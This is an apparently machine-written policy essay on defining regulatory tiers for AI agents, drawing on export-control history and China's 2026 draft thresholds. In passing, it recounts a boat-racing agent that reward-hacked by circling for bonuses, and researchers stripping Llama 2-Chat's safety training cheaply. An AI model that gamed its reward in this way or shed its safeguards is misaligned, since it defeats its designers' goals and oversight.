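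The same limits also produce false negatives if the concern is broader than nuclear weapons. A cheap drone that flies 1,000 km with 50 kg of explosives is outside Category I because its payload is a tenth of the limit. It can't carry a typical nuclear warhead, but hundreds of these drones could badly damage a city's power supply.

### Gaming cards and AI chips

Some products have both harmless and dangerous uses. Graphics cards draw video game scenes by doing many simple calculations at once, and training a neural network requires the same kind of computation. The US chip entry exempts consumer chips only if their total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800.

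Nvidia's RTX 4090, its most powerful gaming card in 2023, performs about 660 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so

TPP = 660 × 8 = 5,280

The entry covers the RTX 4090, even though most buyers wanted the card for games. Nvidia soon released a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D.

The Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on how it should separate data-centre chips from consumer ones. In *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), experts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considered the problem partly intractable. Developing a leading general-purpose model takes thousands to tens of thousands of controlled chips. Leading specialised models, such as those that predict protein sequences or steer robots, need only tens to hundreds, and a developer can build one fairly cheaply on gaming cards.

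Suppose such a model needs 10²² FLOP of training compute, a thousandth of the EU's threshold, and that each gaming card delivers 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. With 100 cards, training takes

10²² / (100 × 10¹⁴) = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 12 days

Lowering the chip threshold would make it harder for a weapons laboratory to get gaming cards, but it would also require licences for many more of them. Raising it would free gamers from licensing but give the laboratory access to better cards. No technical parameter can separate the two cases, because a card has the same specifications whether a teenager or a weapons laboratory uses it.

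### Four agents, three thresholds

The same errors appear when a regulator tries to classify agents. Four invented agents show how much the result depends on the parameter:

- **A strong coder** works in a sealed test environment, with no internet access and no passwords to live systems.
- **A weaker agent with payment authority** pays a company's suppliers and can spend up to $50,000 without approval.
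- **A small biology agent** designs proteins and is good enough to help someone make a toxin more dangerous. It saves its designs to a file.
- **A general assistant** answers questions and drafts emails, which its user then sends.

The regulator considers three thresholds. The first covers agents whose model took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The second covers agents with a 50% time horizon of at least eight hours on software tasks. The third covers agents that can spend money or change live systems without approval.

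| Agent | Training compute | Software test | Affordances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong coder | In (5 × 10²⁵) | In (16 hours) | Out |
| Weaker agent with payment authority | Out (3 × 10²⁴) | Out (1 hour) | In |
| Small biology agent | Out (2 × 10²³) | Out (10 minutes) | Out |
| General assistant | In (4 × 10²⁵) | Out (6 hours) | Out |

Whether these results are errors depends on the tier's purpose. A tier meant to keep dangerous capabilities from hostile users should include the strong coder and the biology agent. The coder is harmless while it stays sealed, but a thief who copied its model could give it internet access and passwords. The compute threshold correctly includes the coder, but it wrongly includes the assistant and misses the biology agent. The software test misses only the biology agent. The affordance threshold is the worst of the three because it misses both dangerous agents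 and includes one of little use to an attacker.

A tier meant to prevent accidents by ordinary operators should contain only the agent with payment authority. For this tier, the affordance threshold classifies all four agents correctly, the compute threshold misclassifies three, and the software test misclassifies two.

Even if a regulator put every agent that crossed any of the three thresholds in the higher tier, the biology agent would stay in the lower one. Its model is small, and the software test measures a skill it doesn't need. The only action it can take is saving a file, and the danger comes from what a person could do with that file.

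One remedy is a separate threshold for the field. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a much lower one, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower threshold would have covered the biology agent, a toxin model trained with 2 × 10²³ operations, but also an equally large model for designing laundry enzymes. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer could match the biology agent with less than 10²³ operations after about eight months. Testing whether an agent helps people with dangerous biology would be slower and more expensive, but it could distinguish the toxin model from the enzyme model.

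An overall error rate can hide this kind of gap. Suppose that 18 of the 20 dangerous agents in the first example are skilled at software and the other two are specialised biology agents. A software test that catches all 18 catches 90% of the dangerous agents, but it misses both biology agents, however many times the regulator repeats it. A regulator should therefore estimate error rates separately for each kind of harm.

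### Rules that rely on failing proxies

Tier rules and control lists both use a proxy, something easy to measure or describe that stands in for the danger. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) calls the failure of such rules governance misspecification, which *The Governance Misspecification Problem* defines as occurring when "a legal rule relies unsuccessfully on proxy terms or metrics". The term comes from AI safety research, where a system is misspecified if it pursues a measurable stand-in for its designers' real goal. For example, OpenAI researchers rewarded an agent for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle and collect bonuses, crashing and catching fire, without ever finishing the race.

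In the article's terms, a rule with false positives is overinclusive and one with false negatives is underinclusive. Some errors of both kinds are often worth accepting to get a rule that people can follow. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but it is much easier to obey and enforce than an order to "drive safely". A few misclassified agents therefore don't show that a threshold has failed.

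In 2011 Nevada defined an autonomous vehicle as one that uses artificial intelligence, sensors and satellite positioning to drive itself without a human's active intervention. According to LawAI, commentators soon noticed that this technically included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace the law. Defining an AI agent as any software that uses AI to act without a person's approval would similarly include spam filters.

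An underinclusive rule can fail just as completely. In 1992 Congress required makers of digital music recorders to pay royalties, but the law's definition excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. When the Rio, an early MP3 player, came out less than six years later, a court found that the law didn't apply because the device copied music only from a computer.

The export cases went wrong for different reasons, and each has a likely counterpart in rules for agents.

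| Cause | Export control case | What the United States or its partners tried | Possible counterpart for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantity | MTOPS for computers | Count only 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, weighted by design | Training compute, when the danger comes from permissions |
| Vague function | Intrusion software | Narrower wording, exemptions and a broad licence exception | "Agents that can modify other software" |
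| Changed technology | Missile limits for drones | A speed test, then review as aircraft | Test limits set when agents ran for minutes, applied to agents that run for days |
| Shared hardware | TPP for gaming cards | Exclude consumer chips below a higher threshold | A skill that attackers and defenders both need |

LawAI's account fits the MTOPS case especially well, though LawAI slightly overstates the point when it says that the measure eventually bore no significant relation to the purpose of the controls. In 2001, the Defense Department still saw military advantages in stand-alone machines over clusters. The account fits gaming cards less well, because regulators can replace a bad formula or a vague phrase but can't write a technical threshold that separates two identical cards.

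LawAI expects compute thresholds for AI to become both overinclusive and underinclusive soon after governments adopt them. To show how fast the cost of a fixed capability can fall, it notes that training a basic image classifier to 93% accuracy cost $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell nearly fourfold a year, partly because computing got cheaper and partly because methods improved.

As with outdated computer thresholds, companies report false positives but have no reason to report false negatives. Most of the changes that followed narrowed the controls. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that oversight systems should be able to detect when their own measures are failing, instead of just replacing each test after it breaks.

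For a tier rule, this means examining some of the agents the rule left out, which takes a lot of work when dangerous agents are rare. In the first example, two of the 933 unflagged agents were of real concern. A regulator that examined 100 of the 933 at random would have only about a 20% chance of finding at least one of them, and would have to examine about 270 for an even chance. A regulator with a limited budget would do better to look first where the rule is likely to miss dangerous agents, such as among small models trained for biology.

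## Tiers by capability and tiers by use

A threshold on graphics cards can't distinguish a teenager from a weapons laboratory if both have the same card, so a regulator could look instead at who has the card and what they do with it. Regulators face the same choice with AI agents. They can assign an agent to a capability-based tier according to what it can do, regardless of its use, or to a use-based tier according to the purpose or setting of its use.

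### The case for capability

The argument for capability-based tiers has four premises:

1. An agent can cause a harm only if it is able to bring that harm about, alone or by helping a person.
2. Testers can find out what an agent is able to do before its developer releases it.
3. Nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose agent.
4. Some users will lie about their purpose.

If all four hold, a regulator should set duties by ability, before release, and ignore what anyone says the agent is for.

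The third premise is hard to dispute. In 2002, Defense Department officials told GAO that they had no inventory of how their own government used computers for national security, and that compiling one might be impossible. A list of dangerous uses for agents would also have to include uses devised by people its compilers don't know.

The fourth is equally strong for deliberate misuse, since someone planning to break into a network won't disclose it on a form. It matters much less for accidents, because a hospital, for example, has little reason to hide that its agent manages patient records.

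The second premise is only partly true, because a test gives a lower bound on capability that depends on the tools and budget the testers chose. But a test gives the regulator some evidence before anything has gone wrong.

The first premise is flawed because "able" covers both skill and access. An agent needs skill, which comes largely from the model, to break into a defended network, but even a very weak agent can delete a hospital's records if it has the administrator's password. The argument therefore supports capability-based tiers for harms that require skill, but testing a model's skill does little to show which agents could cause harms that require only access.

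### The case for use

The argument for use-based tiers also has four premises:

1. Harm occurs in a setting, so the same agent can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another.
2. A regulator can tell the dangerous settings from the harmless ones in advance.
3. Most settings are harmless.
4. Duties cost money, and duties on harmless uses waste it.

*Toward Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) gives an example that supports the first premise. A bank's algorithm may need few safeguards if it flags possible fraud for a person to review. The same algorithm needs stronger ones if it declines transactions by itself.

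The last two premises can matter a great deal. Suppose businesses deploy one model 1,000 times, 30 of them in dangerous settings, and keeping logs and limiting permissions costs $20,000 per deployment. A capability-based tier that covers the model would cost $20 million, while a use-based tier would cost $600,000.

But this saving applies only to duties that operators carry out for each deployment. A developer tests a model and guards its weights once, however many customers it has. Exempting the 970 harmless deployments doesn't reduce that work, and anyone who steals the weights can use them for other purposes.

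The second premise is the weak one, because a setting can change without anyone deciding to change it. Engin and Hand describe medical systems that hospitals introduce as advisers. Doctors come to trust the system and rarely override it, so it effectively makes the decisions, even though its official purpose hasn't changed. An agent's setting can change even faster, because a new instruction is enough to change it.

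### The two tracks of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a track for each approach.

| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| What decides the tier | Intended use, or a role in certain regulated products | Capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Who has most of the duties | The company that provides the system | The developer of the model |
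| Examples of duties | Manage risks, make the system accurate and robust, register it in an EU database | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |

Lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk uses until December 2027 or later. The compute threshold for the capability tier is already going out of date.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how model developers can meet their duties. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, every developer that follows it must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also test the model with tools and surrounding software, so the model track partly accounts for agents.

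Gardhouse and colleagues argue that neither track fits agents well. The high-risk track classifies a system by the intended use that the provider states before the sale. The model track classifies mainly by capability, using training compute as a proxy. But an agent's danger also depends on its surroundings, tools and permissions, which an operator can change after both classifications, so the risk can rise while the legal duties stay the same.

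If a university connects its travel-booking agent to the admissions mailbox and a clerk asks the agent to rank the applicants, the agent now has a high-risk use. But the company that sold the agent classified it long before the clerk's request.

The Act partly addresses this. Under an amendment that lawmakers adopted in June 2026, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider. The original provider must then share documentation and known failures with them and give them access for testing. So the clerk's request may have made the university a provider of high-risk AI under the Act, probably without anyone there realizing it.

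The original provider doesn't have to help if it "clearly specified" that customers should not adapt the system for high-risk uses. Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 give providers a strong reason to specify this, because they treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A provider that writes this exclusion carefully would probably avoid both the high-risk duties and the duty to help, and the university would then have to comply without the provider's documentation.

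A disclaimer alone won't be enough if the provider's other materials suggest that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. This makes the rule harder to evade, but it could also make it too broad. Nearly any agent that can read documents and write emails could foreseeably rank job applicants. If regulators read the guidelines strictly, the use-based track would work much like a capability-based one, and many harmless uses would lose their exemption.

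The criticism by Gardhouse and colleagues is therefore more convincing for affordances than for purpose. The Act has a mechanism for a change of purpose, though it depends on someone noticing the change. But an operator who gives an AI travel agent a larger budget and an administrator's password hasn't changed its purpose, and neither track responds to the new permissions.

Someone also has to check what operators are doing. Germany's draft law proposed 100 full-time staff for its national AI authority. If each of them inspected one deployment a day, 200 days a year, they could check 20,000 deployments annually. If the country had 50,000 deployments, they could inspect each one only every two and a half years, but an operator could change a deployment's permissions in a minute.

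### Monitoring exported computers

For years, the United States tried to control computer exports by how the computers would be used. Under the separate thresholds it set in 1996, civilian buyers in Russia or China could buy, without a licence, a computer three and a half times as fast as military buyers could. The system worked only if exporters knew who their customers were, and military buyers had a reason to order through a civilian company. The government stopped using separate thresholds in 2000.

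Officials also controlled use through licence conditions. A licence for a powerful computer typically specified where the buyer had to keep it and how they could use it, and American officials were supposed to visit and check. The Chinese government decided when visits in China took place. In January 2002, a senior Commerce Department official testified that more than 700 checks were still outstanding. GAO concluded that nobody knew the true uses of many exported computers, or their effect on national security.

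Better computers also made the forbidden uses harder to observe. GAO cited a 2001 government assessment that found weapons programmes could use powerful computers to reduce or eliminate visible activities such as live weapons tests. Agents could have a similar effect, because a group that hires twenty hackers leaves more traces for investigators than one that runs twenty agents on its own hardware.

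The American inspectors had an unusually hard job because they needed permission from the government whose military they were worried about. A regulator has more power at home. EU authorities, for example, can inspect business premises without notice. Developers can also monitor the agents they host. The failure in China applies most to users outside the regulator's reach, including anyone who runs a downloaded model privately.

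### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The United States has since returned to controlling use, because its thresholds for AI chips couldn't stop Chinese companies from renting them. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules. A Chinese company already needed a licence to have advanced chips delivered to its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian owner without one.

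A lower TPP threshold would not have solved this, because a chip in a Malaysian data centre has the same TPP whether the customer is a local bank or a Chinese AI developer. A threshold that kept the chip from the developer would also have kept it from the bank. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by August 2026 a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice.

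The rule that followed in November depends on where the data centre's customers have their headquarters. It applies only if exporters know that Chinese or other restricted customers will get a "significant" volume of computing power, which the rule sets at more than 12 million TPP. Officials decide each application case by case. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to

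12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s, which have about the same TPP as H100s, would have been at 2.7 times the limit. A company that stayed exactly at the limit could perform 7.5 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations per second at peak. If it used 40% of that capacity, a training run as large as the EU's threshold would take

10²⁵ / (0.4 × 7.5 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 13 months

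The rule therefore leaves room for modest projects but makes it very slow to train a leading model at a single site.

The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows its visitors, on the grounds that they "do not pose the same national security threat". The exemption shows the main attraction of use-based control, which is that an online shop can keep renting chips that a weapons programme can't. But this kind of control depends on customers being honest about their use, because a recommender system can run on the same chips as a language model and the data centre's owner usually can't tell which one a customer is running.

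This end-use control also has technical and corporate conditions. A licence requirement applies only if the chips are on the control list, the customer has the wrong headquarters, the quantity is above the limit **and** the work isn't a recommender system. As with the 2022 chip rule, a company that wants to avoid the rule needs to fail only one condition:

- **Chips:** rent ones that are below the list's own thresholds.
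- **Headquarters:** rent through a company based somewhere else.
- **Quantity:** rent 700 H100s in each of several data centres.
- **Use:** describe the work as a recommender system.

Officials anticipated some of this. Suppliers must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, and where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters also matters. Data centres count as one if their owners network them to share resources and balance workloads, according to Morrison Foerster. Splitting the work among unconnected sites would considerably slow the training of a large model, but it would hinder someone running thousands of agents much less, because separate copies exchange little data.

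The rule also covers later changes, which the EU AI Act handles less well for agents. If a data centre imports chips for local customers and later starts serving Chinese customers above the limit, it needs a licence then. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get one. A similar rule for agents would impose new duties when an operator adds a dangerous permission, even if the agent was harmless when the operator bought it.

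The same rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). So the Malaysian bank needs a licence after all, whatever it plans to do with the chips. Officials apparently doubted that they could police use well enough without also controlling destinations. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, so it is too early to know how well either part works.

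### Regulating the developer

The remote access rule partly regulates entities, because it depends on where a company is headquartered. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that AI developers also be regulated as entities. A regulator would decide which companies need supervision and examine how they run their whole operation, instead of classifying each model or agent.

Regulating companies by their research spending would avoid several problems with technical thresholds. A company can keep a training run just below 10²⁵ FLOP, but it can't easily hide a billion-dollar research budget. Supervision would also cover models that the company uses internally but hasn't released. Some duties, such as protecting employees who report dangers, make sense only for a whole company.

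Recent laws in California and New York have moved in this direction. Gardhouse and colleagues describe them as shifting the trigger for heavier duties from the technology towards characteristics of the developer. But the laws concentrate on large developers, so they may miss highly capable agents from smaller companies. For example, a firm with ten employees could build the small biology agent described earlier.

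Regulating large developers also does nothing about a hospital that gives its agent too many permissions. Health authorities already regulate hospitals as entities, but they would still have to decide which of a hospital's agents need precautions. Supervising companies therefore works better as an addition to tiers than as a replacement for them.

### Tiers of access

Attackers and defenders need much the same hacking skills, so a capability-based tier can't separate them. A regulator could instead assign tiers to the people who want to use the agent. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes three tiers of access. Anyone could use the first anonymously for learning. Researchers and businesses would have to register for much of the second, with stricter checks for more capable systems. The third, for the most capable systems, would be open only to vetted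 organisations, and the provider would log their use and could revoke their access.

Export licensing already depends on the buyer, since officials can refuse one buyer a chip that they approve for another. Similarly, a security firm could get full use of an agent's hacking skills while the public is refused the same requests. Tiers by use can therefore avoid restricting legitimate users, a false positive that no capability test can remove.

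Access tiers can restrict a capability only until an open-weight model matches it. Toh and Jain would keep the weights of third-tier models private, partly because users can remove a published model's safeguards. They cite researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, one of Meta's open-weight models, for less than $200 of computing. But a country that adopts the scheme can't stop a developer elsewhere from publishing an equally capable model, which people who failed the vetting could then download.

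Vetting also mostly addresses bad intentions. A hospital would pass any reasonable check and could still let its agent delete the records.

### Continuous tracking

Engin and Hand object to fixed categories as such. They propose following each system along three dimensions:

- **Decision authority:** whether people or the system make the decisions.
- **Process autonomy:** how far the system works without human intervention.
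- **Accountability:** how responsibility for the results is divided.

The main illustration is a system that dispatches a city's ambulances and other emergency services. At first, human dispatchers make most decisions and responsibility is clear. As the city relies on it more, the system acts in real time, and responsibility spreads among dispatchers, developers and city managers. A classification made at the start would not reflect these changes.

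They would keep categories but build them on these measurements. Doctors do something similar with body mass index, a continuous number with category boundaries at 25 and 30. Lenders score borrowers on a continuous scale and move the loan cut-off as economic conditions change.

Tracking directly addresses the problem of changing affordances, and some of it would be easy. A hospital could count how often its doctors override the system. If the override rate falls from 10% to almost zero, the system has gained authority, regardless of the role described in its instruction manual.

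But these measurements are noisy. Suppose doctors override 2% of recommendations, and the hospital checks 200 recommendations each month. It should find four overrides on average, but it will find one or none in about 9% of months by chance alone. If that result moved the system to a higher tier, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be

1 − 0.91¹² ≈ 68%

Requiring the same result three months in a row would cut this to under 1%, but a real change would then take at least three months to count. Engin and Hand warn that categories that shift too easily react to noise and leave companies uncertain about their duties.

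The three dimensions also leave out skill. A model that can break into corporate networks may have the same authority, autonomy and accountability as one that can't. Continuous tracking helps an operator that wants to avoid accidents, but it needs cooperation that an attacker won't give.

### A combined scheme

Capability and use can both count if capability sets the minimum tier and the other factors can only raise it. An assessor scores each agent from 1 to 3 on capability (C), affordances (A) and use (U), and then

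tier = the highest of C, A and U

Toh and Jain have a similar rule. Their tiers depend on an agent's capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its purpose and safety record. The agent goes in the highest tier it reaches on any of these, so a harmless declared purpose can't lower the tier set by its capability.

In a simple version, tier 1 has no special duties. Tier 2 requires precautions against accidents, such as logs, spending limits and human approval for risky actions. Tier 3 adds protection against hostile users, such as testing before release and secure storage of the weights. The four agents from the earlier example, with one addition, would then score as follows:

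| Agent | C | A | U | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong coder in a sealed environment | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Weaker agent that can spend $50,000 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Small biology agent | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| General assistant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same assistant, ranking job applicants | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The combined scheme finds all three agents of concern in the earlier example, which no single threshold did. It finds the biology agent only because the assessor tested its biology skills. If the assessor had used only a software test, the agent would have scored 1 on everything.

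The developer would supply the evidence for C before release, preferably to an independent evaluator. The operator would determine A and U at deployment and again after any important change. A travel-booking agent that gets an administrator's password would move up a tier, even though its model and purpose are the same. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the EU AI Act lacks this adjustment.

Under the combined scheme, an attacker would have less to gain by lying about the purpose. If tiers depended only on use, an attacker who claimed to run a travel service would avoid every duty. The combined scheme keeps a dangerous model in tier 3 regardless of its claimed use.

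### Objections to the combined scheme

A capability minimum puts harmless deployments of strong models in the top tier. An assistant that can only read the staff handbook would be in tier 3 if it ran on GPT-6.2 Astra. As strong models become cheaper, most office assistants could end up in tier 3, which would remove the main advantage of use-based tiers.

The best reply is to base each duty on the score that triggered it. If an agent is in tier 3 because of its model, the extra duties should apply to whoever controls the model's weights. OpenAI would have to test and guard the model, and the office with the handbook assistant would have no extra duties. The sealed coder's operator would not have to set spending limits for an agent that can't spend anything. But a tier would then no longer be a single set of duties, and a company would need all three scores to know what the law requires of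 it.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, a duty to guard them no longer makes sense, and attackers who download them will ignore the other duties. An open-weight model's capability score therefore matters mainly before publication, when a developer or regulator can still decide to hold the weights back.

Toh and Jain point out that a safety test of the original model may not hold for later, modified versions. A company that retrains a model on hacking tasks could raise its C from 1 to 3 while the original developer's paperwork still lists it as 1. Whoever makes a substantial change would need to test the model again. Toh and Jain suggest provisionally placing a system in the next tier up until someone supplies the missing evidence, which would at least give companies a reason to test.

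Taking the highest of three scores also multiplies mistakes. If each score wrongly comes out too high for 5% of harmless agents, and the errors are independent, the share of harmless agents in too high a tier is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

With 980 harmless agents, that is about 140 false positives, compared with 49 for a single test. A regulator could accept this for light duties such as keeping logs. For heavier duties, operators should be able to appeal by showing which score is wrong, which is easier if each factor has its own score than if there is only an overall rating.

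Finally, two of the three scores depend on what operators report, and the 700 unfinished checks in China show what can happen when officials can't verify such reports. The risk is smaller for a hospital than for a foreign weapons laboratory, because the hospital will have to explain any accident and investigators can compare its reports with the agent's logs. An operator who keeps no logs and reports nothing would escape notice until something went wrong. To find such operators earlier, a regulator could check other sources, such as the hosting company's billing records or the bank that issued the agent's payment card.

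## How to write a tier definition

In October 2026 the Chinese government tried to define advanced AI agents in numbers. Its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to an existing export control list. According to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation of the previous version, the list bans the export of some technologies outright and restricts the export of many more under other Chinese laws.

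### China's draft thresholds

The ministries published the additions as a draft in Announcement No. 48 and took comments until 15 November, but one requirement applied immediately. According to Xinhua's (新华网) *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), from 16 October until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign party take control of its owner.

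Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, connects the rule on foreign control to Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities prohibited the purchase in April 2026. A rule covering only software sales would not have applied to this deal, because Meta was buying the whole company.

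Rong also gives the thresholds for restricted models and agents. Any one row of the table is enough to put a technology on the list.

| Entry | Test |
|---|---|
| Model | Computation of at least 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Model | At least 2 trillion model parameters (trained numbers) |
| Model | Capability in the world's top ten |
| Agent: planning | Splits a task into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with at least 80% accuracy in the splitting and 90% success on the subtasks |
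| Agent: teamwork | At least 60 agents working together at once, in at most twice a single agent's time, with at least 85% consistency |
| Agent: tools | At least 200 third-party tools, with at least 90% accuracy in choosing among them and 90% success in combining three or more |

Agents can also enter the restricted list by meeting several conditions at once, including one on the depth of their decisions.

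Other entries depend on training data or use. The draft restricts the export of models trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" and prohibits exporting those trained on the more sensitive "core data". It also prohibits exporting high-performance agents that are specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

### The model tests

The draft joins its three model tests with "or", so a developer that meets any one of them goes on the list. This helps when a model misses one of the tests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters are below the threshold, but Rong says that it ranks in the world's top ten, so it meets the third test.

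Size and computation can also diverge widely. By the usual estimate of 6 × N × D, a model that uses all of its 2 trillion parameters for every token reaches 10²⁶ FLOP after training on

10²⁶ / (6 × 2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.3 trillion tokens

Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. A model of the same size that uses 50 billion per token would reach 10²⁶ FLOP only after training on about 330 trillion tokens, far more text than developers usually train on. It would therefore meet the size test but not the compute test.

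Both fixed numbers will go out of date. Science and Technology Daily's (科技日报) *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 already had 2.8 trillion parameters in July 2026, and TMTPost's (钛媒体) *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* put Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 at 3.5 trillion a few weeks later. If models keep growing, the size test will cover a growing number of ordinary ones. Developers will also learn to build equally capable models below both numbers. A developer that planned a model with 2.1 trillion parameters could also cut it by about 5%, to 1.99 trillion, and would probably lose little capability.

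The top-ten test doesn't age in this way, but like other relative thresholds, it makes a model's status depend on its competitors. If three better American models come out, a company in Hangzhou might no longer need a licence for an unchanged model. The test also needs an official ranking, because developers can keep a model off a public one by not submitting it.

A further provision excludes technology already in the public domain, for example because its developer has published the weights. Rong expects this to exempt the open versions of Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but not Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, a closed model with over 2 trillion parameters. The exclusion applies only to the published model. Unlike the self-adjusting threshold that the United States abandoned, it does not exempt a closed model when a better one is free to download.

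Publishing a technology is also an easy way to avoid export controls on it. According to Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), companies that want to open-source a listed AI technology would get a nearly automatic licence. A developer could therefore get permission to release its weights to everyone more easily than permission to license them to one foreign company.

Whether the nearly automatic licence for open-sourcing is a flaw depends on what the draft is for. The commerce ministry gave two reasons for listing AI technology: preventing dangerous uses and encouraging open cooperation. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) stressed a third, keeping core technologies in China. The licence encourages open cooperation but makes dangerous uses harder to prevent, since anyone, including an attacker, can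 download published weights.

### The agent tests

The planning test sounds demanding, but an agent can pass it and still fail nearly every long task. If the subtasks are independent and the agent completes each with 90% probability, its chance of completing all 20 is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

If the agent also splits only 80% of tasks correctly, it finishes about one in ten tasks. An agent that can manage only 19 subtasks but completes each with 99% probability finishes about 83% of its chains and stays off the list.

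The test also depends on what counts as a subtask. An agent that books a train journey might reach 20 subtasks by opening the website, entering the stations, choosing a date and so on, without doing anything worrying. Its developer could report the same work as five larger subtasks. Counting subtasks therefore catches many ordinary agents and is easy to evade. It will also catch more ordinary agents each year, because agents are quickly learning to complete longer tasks.

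The tool test has a similar problem. An office assistant connected to 200 calendars, mailboxes and booking services meets the threshold. An agent with only a terminal has one tool, but it can use that tool to write as many others as it needs. A developer could also combine 200 connections into a single "office services" tool.

The teamwork test is more interesting because it is a rare attempt to deal with aggregation. It would cover a thousand cheap agents that attack a network together, even if each is weak. But a developer could sell software that coordinates at most 59 agents, and a customer could run two such groups and pass messages between them. The time condition is also odd, because a team can qualify even if it takes up to twice as long as one agent would.

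The 60 agents might not be dangerous, either. A bank whose customer service agents share information about fraud could meet the same conditions, and the three numbers would not distinguish the bank from the attackers.

The conditions within each agent test are joined by "and", so a developer can avoid the tool test by lowering either the number of tools or the accuracy. Accuracy is easy to lower if the developer chooses the questions, because a good agent will score 89% if they are hard enough.

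The prohibited agent entry combines use and performance in the same way. A powerful general-purpose agent that serves thousands of customers would not be "mainly" for defence, even if one of them is an army. But in a scheme that takes the highest of several scores, strong performance alone would be enough.

The ministry also says that letting foreign customers use a restricted model through an app or an API is not an export of model technology, because the technology stays in China. The developer is then responsible for stopping any attacker who signs up, no matter how many thresholds the model crosses.

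### The cyber entries

The draft prohibits exports of technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restricts exports of technology for using AI to find software flaws. The ministry says the prohibited technology could help someone attack critical systems or get around national defences.

These descriptions name functions, as the "intrusion software" entry did, and defenders and attackers perform some of the same functions. To check whether a flaw is serious, a security engineer often writes a small attack that exploits it. An agent that does this for a thousand flaws is performing a restricted function, finding software flaws, and an official could say it is also performing a prohibited one, generating malicious code. Defenders also mutate malicious code to test whether their antivirus software still recognises it.

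A definition based on function doesn't go out of date as a numerical threshold does, and dividing the work among several agents doesn't change the function. But a developer can describe its product as something else, such as a tool for testing software. To separate the two entries, officials would need a criterion that testers can observe, such as whether the agent attacks systems outside a test environment.

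### Drafting devices

Control lists have several standard devices for preventing such problems, each of which has a cost.

**Technical notes** fix the method of measurement so that two exporters get the same number for the same item. A note alone can determine whether a rule applies. Nvidia's H20 stayed just below the US notification band because the chip rules don't count a shortcut called sparsity. If a note had required exporters to count it, the chip's TPP would have been 4,736 instead of 2,368, and Nvidia would have had to notify the government before selling it to China. China's planning test needs a note that defines a subtask and specifies who chooses the tasks. But a fixed method becomes outdated, and it shows designers exactly what to work around.

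Joining tests with "or" catches more dangerous agents but wrongly flags more harmless ones, while "and" does the opposite. Suppose a rule has three tests with independent errors, and each test catches 90% of dangerous agents and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Joined with "or", the tests catch 99.9% of dangerous agents and wrongly flag about 14% of harmless ones. Joined with "and", they catch about 73% of dangerous agents and wrongly flag about 0.01% of harmless ones.

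| Rule | Dangerous agents caught | Harmless agents flagged | Tests a designer has to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three ("and") | 73% | 0.01% | 1 |
| At least two of three | 97% | 0.7% | 2 |
| Any one ("or") | 99.9% | 14% | 3 |

"At least two of three" is a good compromise here, though real tests often share blind spots.

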